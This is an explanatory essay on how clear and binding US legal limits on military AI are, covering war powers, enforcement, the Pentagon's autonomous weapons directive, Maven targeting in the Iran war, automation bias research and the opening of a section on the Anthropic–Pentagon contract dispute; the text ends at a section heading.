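# Legal limits on the use of AI for military, offensive and other high-stakes tasks: how clear and binding they can be

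## What makes a legal limit clear and binding

Legal limits on military and other high-stakes AI are the constitutional provisions, treaties, statutes, internal directives and contract terms that restrict what a government may do with artificial intelligence when lives or basic liberties are at stake. A limit is clear if the people it applies to can tell beforehand what it forbids, and binding if someone can enforce it when they would rather not comply. Some of this law is old and was written only with human soldiers and officials in mind, and much of the rest is still in draft. US senators introduced at least six bills on military AI in the first half of 2026. By 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), Congress had still not passed that year's defense authorization act (NDAA), the annual law that sets military policy and usually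 carries such proposals.

Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. That is one target every 86 seconds on average, but many people use the system at once, so the average doesn't show how long any one officer spent on a strike. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target. A user picks one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but leaves the final decision to a person.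 Does any law specify what that person must do before firing?

Existing law limits military uses of AI only in general terms. The law of armed conflict, the treaties and custom on how armies may fight, requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, take feasible precautions, and hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive for the military gain. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out that these duties fall on people whether or not they use AI. None of the duties specifies how long a person must spend or what they must check, and as of mid-November 2026 no US statute did either. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't cover the software that proposes targets. A House committee wants to extend it to mission planning and target selection, which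 an analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called a "big change".

Military doctrine is moving toward less human involvement. The Pentagon revised its targeting principles in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. The new text describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, while commanders stay responsible for obeying the law of war. A moderator noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* that the admiral who ran the Iran campaign has said humans make the final decisions to strike. His statement describes current practice. Commanders have a legal duty and may be held responsible for failing to meet it, but they cannot look up what it requires.

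### The levels of law and who can change them

| Level | Who can change it | What a change takes |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Congress and the states | Two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states |
| Treaty | The countries that joined it | Their agreement; the United States joins with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate |
| Statute | Congress and the president | A majority in both houses and a signature, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto |
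| Directive | The head of the department, or the president | An order |
| Contract | The government and the supplier | Agreement, or one side's refusal to renew |

Treaties do not fit neatly into this ranking. In US courts a treaty has the same rank as a federal statute, so a later act of Congress can override it, and the Supreme Court held in 2008 that courts cannot enforce some treaties until Congress passes a law to implement them. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The United States could therefore owe other countries a duty to keep humans in control of weapons even though US courts could not enforce that duty.

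A directive is a department's internal order. It can tightly bind a colonel, who has no power to change it, but it binds the secretary of defense much less. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and ordered a review every year. Congress had no vote on that. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA* that, under a 2024 provision, the Pentagon must brief the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive. The committees can then object or legislate.

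Contracts are weaker still as a public safeguard, because the government can switch to another supplier. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, a term under which the supplier sets no limits beyond the law. Anthropic would not permit two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply technology for classified networks. A contract that allows any lawful use leaves only the limits set at the levels above it.

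### Rules and standards

A limit's wording matters as much as its legal rank. Lawyers call a limit a rule if anyone can establish a breach from plain facts, as with a fixed number of seconds or a closed list of permitted systems. A standard, such as a duty to keep "appropriate" human control, takes judgment to apply. If Congress required an officer to examine each proposed target for at least three minutes before approving it, a computer log would show whether the officer had complied. Under a standard of appropriate judgment, two honest lawyers could read the same log and disagree about whether the officer had complied.

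The three-minute rule has obvious defects. An officer can open the file, wait three minutes and approve the strike without reading anything. Three minutes is too long when a missile is heading for a ship, and probably too short when deciding whether to strike an apartment building. The number would also suit the software in use when Congress chose it, and might not suit later software.

The fiscal 2026 defense act contains a real example of the same trade-off. In section 1533 Congress told the Pentagon to build a framework for assessing its "major" AI systems, and a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. That threshold is easy to check, but Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users and so may escape the assessment. Elsewhere in the section Congress chose a vaguer standard, requiring the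 Pentagon to set assessment levels by "ultimate use case-based risk", which the act does not define. Basumallik and colleagues have some sympathy for this choice, since performance thresholds in a statute go out of date and are hard to adjust, but they expect the vagueness to make progress difficult to judge.

Legislators decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas whoever applies a standard decides what it requires later. In everyday law that is often a judge, and after enough cases people can predict what "reasonable care" means for a driver or a surgeon. Judges seldom hear disputes over targeting, so the meaning of a military standard comes mostly from lawyers who work for the military or the president. This is probably the best argument for having rules in this field, even clumsy ones.

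Congress can also loosen a rule without turning it into a standard by adding a waiver or a sunset clause. A waiver lets a named official suspend the limit under stated conditions, and a sunset clause ends the limit on a set date unless Congress renews it. Basumallik and colleagues suggest a sunset of one to two years for any detailed law on autonomous weapons. Both devices weaken the limit, because a waiver hands the decision back to an official whom the limit was supposed to restrain, and a sunset clause lets the limit expire without its opponents having to act.

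### What Congress may forbid a commander in chief

It is uncertain whether Congress could impose the three-minute rule, because the Constitution does not clearly separate the military powers of Congress from those of the president. Article I lets Congress declare war, raise armies (with money for no more than two years at a time) and make "Rules for the Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the authority of Congress explains that these powers are the basis for the military's criminal code, which applies to service members anywhere in the world. Article II makes the president commander in chief but does not define the powers of that office.

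The Supreme Court took Congress's side early. During a limited naval war with France around 1800, Congress allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing *to* French ports. The president's orders also covered ships coming *from* French ports, and a captain seized one. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Court refused to give effect to the orders and held the captain liable for damages. The same orders might have been valid had Congress never legislated, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the authority of the president. Defenders of presidential power prefer the *Prize Cases* (1863), in which the Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of the South by five votes to four. That decision is poor support for a president who defies a statute, because Lincoln acted while Congress was out of session and Congress later approved what he did.

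The usual framework dates from 1952. During the Korean War President Truman ordered a seizure of steel mills to head off a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. The opinion that lasted was a concurrence by Justice Robert Jackson, a former attorney general. Jackson, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, began by granting that undefined presidential powers have practical advantages as well as grave dangers. He then sorted presidential acts into three categories, which the Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* sets out as follows:

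1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress, and presidential power is at its maximum.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and the president acts in a "zone of twilight" where both branches may have power.
3. The president acts against the express or implied will of Congress, and presidential power is at its "lowest ebb".

A president who lets commanders approve AI-proposed targets at high speed now acts in the zone of twilight, or on stronger legal ground than that, since Congress pays for the software. If a statute set a three-minute rule, a president who ignored it would be acting with power at its lowest ebb, and could win only by showing that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's reach.

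Scholars have long disagreed about whether any wartime decisions lie beyond that reach, and an essay reposted as The Weaker Party's *From the Constitution Center* (2018) describes them as still "sharply divided". The best-known defender of presidential power is John Yoo, a law professor who served after 2001 in the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), the Justice Department office that tells the executive branch what the law permits. Yoo (2025), in *The War Powers and Original Understanding*, denies that Congress has the central authority for waging hostilities. In earlier work, quoted by Alexander (2015), he gave the president full authority over the amount, method, timing and nature of military force, and left Congress to oppose war decisions through funding and impeachment. "Method" would plainly include how an army picks its targets. Robert Turner, another defender, told the Senate Judiciary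 Committee in 2007 that the Constitution gave presidents discretion over the conduct of war that neither Congress nor the courts were supposed to check.

This side's practical argument is about speed. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration held that an enemy hiding among civilians called for a commander in chief free to act quickly. This side also relies on Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote in 1866 that Congress may pass every law needed to prosecute a war except one that "interferes with the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The Supreme Court repeated the idea in 2006.

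Barron and Lederman (2008), in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb*, examined every instance they could find since 1789 in which a president claimed power to override Congress on the conduct of war. They found that the executive branch made no unequivocal claim of that breadth until 1950, and that the Supreme Court has never struck down a statute for intruding on a commander in chief's decisions about how to fight. Lincoln accepted limits on detention, and Franklin Roosevelt accepted limits on sending troops to Iceland and torpedo boats to Britain. Barron and Lederman concede that Congress may not give command of the forces to somebody else, and that a president might disregard a statute where the nation's survival required it, or in an emergency while Congress was away.

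They have the better case on the history, because Yoo's position requires an exclusive power that presidents did without for a century and a half. Mansour (2026), a Marine and a lawyer, takes up the question closest to the commander's own role in *Congressional Authority to Regulate Military Operations*, and argues that the "Government and Regulation" clause lets Congress enact rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. But a president today would not necessarily give way. Presidents also claim a duty to interpret the Constitution for themselves, and because courts are reluctant to step in, the presidents' reading has usually prevailed in practice.

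A test by the law professor Daniel Maurer, which Mansour describes, may help to divide the president's authority from Congress's. The president makes operational choices that call for a commander's discretion, while Congress can regulate procedures that carry out legal duties. On that test, the president decides whether to bomb a certain bridge tonight. A general requirement that a person verify what a target is before any strike seems to fall within Congress's power. A ban that Congress aimed at one campaign, halfway through it, would be much harder to classify.

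### Where enforcement can fail

If the Pentagon breaks a valid statute, the natural remedy is a lawsuit, but lawsuits work poorly in war. A plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy, and the people with the clearest injuries from a bad strike are dead or are foreigners abroad. Members of Congress have not succeeded either. In 2000 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit that some of them had brought over the air war in Kosovo. Judges can also decline a case as a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to decide. The same court did so in 2010, when the owners of a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory that US missiles had destroyed in 1998 complained that the government had wrongly linked the factory to chemical weapons. One of the Supreme Court's tests for a political question is whether there is an unusual need to stand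 by a political decision already made. *The Power to (Not) Decide* (Dohrman, 2026) considers what that test means for war powers reform.

The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security, so a case about classified targeting software could collapse for lack of proof. Congress may write a private right of action into a law, which lets an injured person sue to enforce it, but this doesn't guarantee that anyone will sue or that the necessary documents will be available. Barron and Lederman expect courts to keep upholding wartime limits where the rights of Americans or of detainees are at stake, but to rule much less often on battlefield restrictions abroad. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, goes further and treats the retreat of the judges, along with the silence of Congress, as a cause of the president's dominance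 over decisions for war.

Even Yoo accepts that Congress has the power of the purse. A ban on spending works well when it names what it bans and comes before a crisis. For example, a 2019 defense act effectively stopped the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Cutting off money in the middle of a war is harder. The two speakers in Executive Functions' *Jeh Johnson on Presidential War Powers*, an interview with a former Pentagon general counsel, agree that Congress must then find the votes with troops in the field and also override a veto. President Trump's 2020 veto of a resolution to end the use of force against Iran shows the difficulty, although that measure did not concern funding. Spending bans are also hard to enforce on software. The same Maven platform handles targeting, planning and the sharing of intelligence with allies, so an auditor would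 struggle to trace which dollar paid for a forbidden use.

Reporting requirements are easier to enact, and Congress relies on them heavily. If the Pentagon waives its directive on autonomous weapons, it must notify the defense committees within 30 days, in unclassified form, and state the reason, the system and the expected duration. The weapon could be used before the committees are told. The Pentagon also doesn't have to send an update if the waiver lasts longer than expected, a gap that Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to close. Congress passed the 1973 War Powers Resolution to restrain presidents from making war alone, but in Ruhl's judgment it now works mainly as a minimal reporting framework. Reports inform legislators, who still need enough votes to act.

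Inspectors general, who investigate federal departments from within, can read files that plaintiffs will never see. They can recommend changes but cannot order a commander to stop. The secretary of defense supervises the Pentagon's inspector general and may by law halt an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence on national security grounds, but must notify Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

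Criminal law carries the heaviest penalties, but prosecutors seldom use it in this area. Congress made certain war crimes a federal offense in 1996, and the Justice Department first brought charges under that law in 2023, against four men fighting on Russia's side in Ukraine. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent, which is hard if an officer believed a wrong label on a screen. Prosecutors also work for the same executive branch that ordered the operation, and they are unlikely to charge anyone for conduct that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) had approved. Presidents can pardon those involved, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling former presidents have had broad immunity for their official acts.

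Military discipline reaches more people. A service member who disobeys a lawful general order commits an offense, and no outside plaintiff has to prove an injury. But under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the president's rules for military trials, a regulation that offers only general guidance may not support a charge. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" looks much like general guidance, while a specific requirement of three minutes does not. Discipline also works down the chain of command, so it can punish a captain who ignores the limit but does little about a secretary who relaxes it or a commander who sets a pace that makes it impossible to follow.

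All of these routes depend on somebody finding out. Service members who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general are legally protected from reprisal. They must report classified matters through approved channels, and they risk prosecution if they go to the press. Officials can also block those channels. For weeks in 2019, the acting director of national intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the law did not require him to forward it. With AI there may be no whistleblower, because an operator who cannot see how the software selected a target may not know that anything went wrong.

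### Four questions to ask of any limit

1. Can one tell in advance what the limit forbids? The test is whether an officer or an engineer could settle it from the text and the plain facts, without asking a lawyer.
2. Who interprets it? An official who wants to act should not also have the last word on what the limit means.
3. Who can stop a breach? At one target every 86 seconds, a body that meets once a quarter can only review what has already happened.
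4. What follows a breach? During the first days of the Iran war a strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and in July 2026 the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation.

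## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's internal policy on weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves. The department issued it in November 2012, before any other country had such a policy, and rewrote it in January 2023. The rewritten text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), was still the latest public version in early December 2026. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, calls the rewrite the first major policy update since 2012 in his annotated edition. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, told reporters it was "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, agrees that the change was not major. The directive sorts weapons by how much they do without a person and requires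 senior officials to approve some of them, but it doesn't prohibit any type of weapon.

### Three classes of weapon

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a certain model.

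If an officer picks out an enemy destroyer and fires a homing missile at it, the directive classes the missile as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back. As a condition for such "fire and forget" weapons, the crew must follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the chosen ship. If the officer instead sent the missile into a busy strait to hit the first warship it recognized, the missile would be autonomous.

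The US Navy's Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that has protected ships from incoming missiles and aircraft since 1980. Its crew normally controls it directly, but can switch on an automatic mode when more threats arrive than a person can track. In that mode the gun selects and engages targets while the crew watches, so it counts as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

A drone that searches an area for military vehicles and attacks those it finds is autonomous too, because its operator has specified only a type of target and hasn't selected particular vehicles. If an operator could watch the video and abort the attack, the drone would be operator-supervised. It would still need senior approval, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense.

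| Weapon | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's point-defense gun in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, while it defends against objects such as missiles |
| Drone that searches an area for vehicles and attacks them | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

These are the easy cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a harder one, in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one. The operator did select a specific group, but the group no longer exists as a formation, and a drone searching for individual tanks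 may find ones that were never part of it.

### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Before a weapon that needs senior review enters formal development, three officials must approve it: the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They review it again before the military fields it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. They check, among other things, that the weapon finishes an engagement within the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, stops or asks an operator for more input. They also check the test results, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and the legal review. The directive calls for a low risk of failure but states that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

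Four groups of weapons skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attack, and fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

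The exemptions are fairly close to rules because they depend on plain facts, such as whether a gun fires at people or at missiles and whether a ship has a crew. Officials must also document why a weapon is exempt, so an inspector inside the department should be able to find the reasoning.

The waiver is much looser. Any of the officials who conduct the review may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive it in cases of "urgent military need", a term the directive doesn't define. A waiver removes both rounds of approval, but the general standard of human judgment still applies, as does a separate duty to have lawyers examine every new weapon.

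Another gap is that research, prototyping and experiments come before the first review, and the directive's definition of "fielding" excludes testing. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026, he said the department would test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Using a weapon against a real enemy looks like operational use, which requires approval, but an official in a hurry could call it an experiment. The directive gives nobody outside the department a way to object.

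Outsiders cannot easily find out how often the review happens. An article in Lawfare recounts that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it. Four years later, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

### Human judgment without a human in the loop

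The directive's best-known sentence requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It doesn't require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, because the directive also sets out how to approve weapons that engage targets "without further intervention". Officials nevertheless often describe the sentence as a promise to keep a human in the loop. In 2026 a Pentagon official told reporters that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

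Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, confirms that his office deliberately left the words "human in the loop" out of the directive. To him, human judgment means that an informed and accountable person decides to use force at some point before the weapon does. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with a computer-vision algorithm and is fired where jamming has cut communications. Nobody can overrule the missile after launch, but Horowitz considers the human judgment sufficient because a commander has authorized the use of force and an operator has fired the missile.

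He also considers a harder example, in which a commander sends uncrewed aircraft into a war zone with orders to attack enemy bombers. The aircraft identify the bombers and launch the missiles. The human judgment is the commander's decision to send them, which might come hours before the first shot. By the same reasoning, orders to attack soldiers in a town would seem to meet the standard, provided that testing had shown the system could carry them out lawfully. Horowitz doubts that it could with current technology, but that is an engineering judgment and may change.

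The sentence also concerns design. It requires the department to build weapons that *allow* judgment, so an officer who approves every target after two seconds hasn't necessarily violated it. The officer may have breached the law of war or the directive's separate requirement of "appropriate care", but those are also standards. According to Just Security, US diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was intentional, because the right level of judgment varies with the setting.

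The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version refers only to an "operator", but this change matters less than it may seem, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

### When software can change the class

A weapon's class depends partly on how the military intends to use it, and a software update can change the class without any change to the hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. The drone can reportedly find a target and carry out a whole mission on its own, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must make the final decision to attack. That requirement makes the drone semi-autonomous, and an update that removed it would make the drone autonomous.

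The 2023 directive covers some of this, including an officer switching a weapon from semi-autonomous to autonomous mode. A weapon with both modes needs senior review, and commanders need approval before they modify or use an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms or intended targets also requires a new review.

The exemption applies to semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are *intended* to act autonomously, and the word "intended" is its weak point. Suppose a manufacturer ships a drone with the autonomous function installed but locked, and the Pentagon says it has no plans to unlock it. The drone can probably skip the review. If a war then goes badly, commanders may have thousands of drones that need only a line of code to become autonomous, and nobody would have reviewed them in that mode. Commanders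 would still need approval, or a waiver, before unlocking them, but the review would take place when the pressure to approve was greatest. An observer watching a drone strike also could not tell which mode the drone was in.

### Targeting software and the pace of the Iran war

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". On the ordinary reading, this leaves out decision-support software such as Maven, which finds and ranks targets but does not itself strike them. But the directive does cover software that is inside a weapon and cues targets to the weapon's operator, and one could argue that targeting software is part of the weapon it directs. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends changing the definition so that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets counts as a weapon system in its own right.

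The directive therefore requires two rounds of approval from senior officials for a drone that hunts for one truck, but none for a program that proposes a thousand targets in a day. This gap matters for the most advanced AI models. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any of them inside an autonomous weapon, but they have reportedly helped to plan strikes in Iran.

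Decision-support software also affects how weapons are classified. A homing missile is semi-autonomous because an operator selected its target, and the directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". If Maven identifies a building and an officer clicks to approve it, the Pentagon would say that the officer selected the target. That is convincing if the officer examined the evidence, but much less so if the officer had no time to.

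Figures from the Iran war give only a rough idea of how much time there was. The first day's total was more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. US forces reportedly struck over 2,000 in the first 96 hours, or about one every 173 seconds. If both totals are about right, the pace over the last three of those four days was roughly one target every 260 seconds.

Many people review targets in parallel, so the average time available per target is the interval between targets multiplied by the number of reviewers. At an interval of 86 seconds, one reviewer would allow 86 seconds per target, 20 reviewers almost half an hour, and 100 reviewers about two hours and 24 minutes. The number of reviewers in the Iran campaign is not public. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that with about 20 people, an Army corps using Maven could do the targeting work that had taken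 more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This suggests that software may reduce the number of reviewers as it raises the number of targets.

Military planners usually prepare many of a war's first targets long before it starts, so some reviews would have taken place before the period the average covers. The average also doesn't show whether several people checked one target while nobody looked closely at another. To find out how carefully people reviewed each target, an investigator would need the log of who opened each file, for how long, and how often they rejected the software's suggestion.

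### Do people check what the machine recommends?

Even half an hour of review does little good if the reviewer simply defers to the software. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it, or to stop looking for evidence.

Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to AI advice in a simulated drone strike. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one image again without its mark, and had to say which it was and whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their answers. When the advice contradicted their identification, they reversed it about 58 percent of the time in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second. They had been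 right about 70 percent of the time before the advice, but did little better than chance after it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Some then received advice from a human analyst and others from an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among people who knew a lot. Training might therefore help, although a short course could leave officers knowing just enough about AI to rely on it too much.

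In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, half of them with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, students with the aid responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though accurate gauges in front of them contradicted it.

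Most of these participants were students or members of the public with nothing at stake, and soldiers who train for months on one system may do better. But in a simulator study by some of the same researchers, 25 airline pilots missed about 55 percent of the problems that the automation failed to report. Something similar happened in war in March 2003, when the software of a US Patriot battery labeled a British Tornado jet as a hostile missile. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

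The experiments show that a person's approval is weak evidence that the person exercised judgment, though they do not show how often officers using Maven defer to it. A policy that requires only that a weapon's design allow judgment provides no way to distinguish approval from judgment.

### The directive in 2026

At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn't keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). He was replying to Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, who said the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". The administration wanted $55 billion for the Pentagon's main autonomous weapons group, up from $225 million. Michael cited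 better technology, new threats and lessons from Iran, and expected the policy to change more often in future. His office is one of those that must approve autonomous weapons before development.

On 5 June, President Trump signed the memorandum that ordered the update. The 90-day deadline passed on 3 September. The memorandum requires the secretary to ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and to keep the directive consistent with a broader policy of faster adoption. It does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires AI systems to be controllable, but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when needed, which is a weaker requirement than approval in advance. Trump's signature alone also cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and the guidance issued under it,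 which had included a list of forbidden uses of AI.

As of early December, press reports had not mentioned a revised directive. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. According to NDTV, that doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply any. In June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth with questions about the update, covering targeting recommendations from decision-support software as well as weapons. He had not received a reply when he spoke to NOTUS the following week.

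Hegseth announced on 30 September that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that sets deadlines of 7 January for choosing the commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Vincent writes that the new command needs statutory authorization. *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, disagrees in part, saying that the president can create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, but that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. Support in Congress looked tenuous in December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support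 Looks Tenuous*. If Congress does not act, according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

The 2023 directive applies to every combatant command, so it would bind the new command. But the new command would help to develop autonomous weapons as well as use them, and its success would depend on fielding them quickly. Hegseth has already shortened other reviews by memo. In September he told the department to finish legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, but one who approves it has no comparable duty, which gives a cautious reviewer a reason to approve.

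### Why keep the standard flexible?

Missile defense is the clearest reason not to require a person to approve every shot. If a ship detects a missile 15 kilometers away and the missile flies at 300 meters a second, the crew has 50 seconds. A law that required approval, or a fixed minimum wait, could leave the crew too little time to save the ship. The Navy used Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea, and hardly anyone argues that it should have turned off the automatic mode. Jamming is another reason, because a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack can't do so once the enemy cuts the link.

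The threats also change faster than Congress legislates. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be out of date after six months. Excessive caution also has drawbacks. Horowitz reports that for a decade many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons, and held back from developing them. He takes this as a reason to explain the policy better, but it is also evidence that the policy's users could not tell what it required.

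These arguments justify an exception for defense more than they justify a vague standard for everything. The directive already contains that exception, worded clearly enough for an engineer to apply. A limit could let a gun fire automatically at missiles and still require a person to verify the target before a planned strike on a building, when there are usually minutes or hours to do so.

The strongest objection to the directive is that the Pentagon controls it. The Pentagon wrote it, and its under secretary for policy issues the guidance on how to apply it. The officials who approve weapons and the deputy who grants waivers all answer to the secretary. The directive sets no penalty of its own for a breach. The secretary can also weaken it without amending it, by cutting the staff who carry it out. In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose test standards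 the directive relies on, to about half its size.

The rules for AI outside the directive are even weaker. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects for a report in October 2026. Four said the requirements for their projects did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the director of the review pointed out that the principles rest on a memo, which has less standing than a formal department instruction.

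Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update, because the military wants weapons that work. That incentive guards against a drone that attacks its own side, but it protects civilians less well, since a weapon can hit exactly what the software chose and still kill the wrong people. Horowitz thinks Congress could help by passing a law that keeps humans central to decisions about force. Small Wars Journal reports that a provision in the Senate's defense bill would write the directive into law. This would stop a secretary from repealing it with an order, but would leave the word "appropriate" as vague as it is now.

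## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over contract limits

A secretary of defense can unilaterally change the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but needs the supplier's agreement to change a contract. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using its Claude AI models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, two limits that went beyond existing law. When the company refused to drop these limits in early 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain. One federal court has struck down that designation, and another has upheld a parallel one.

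### From contract to blacklist

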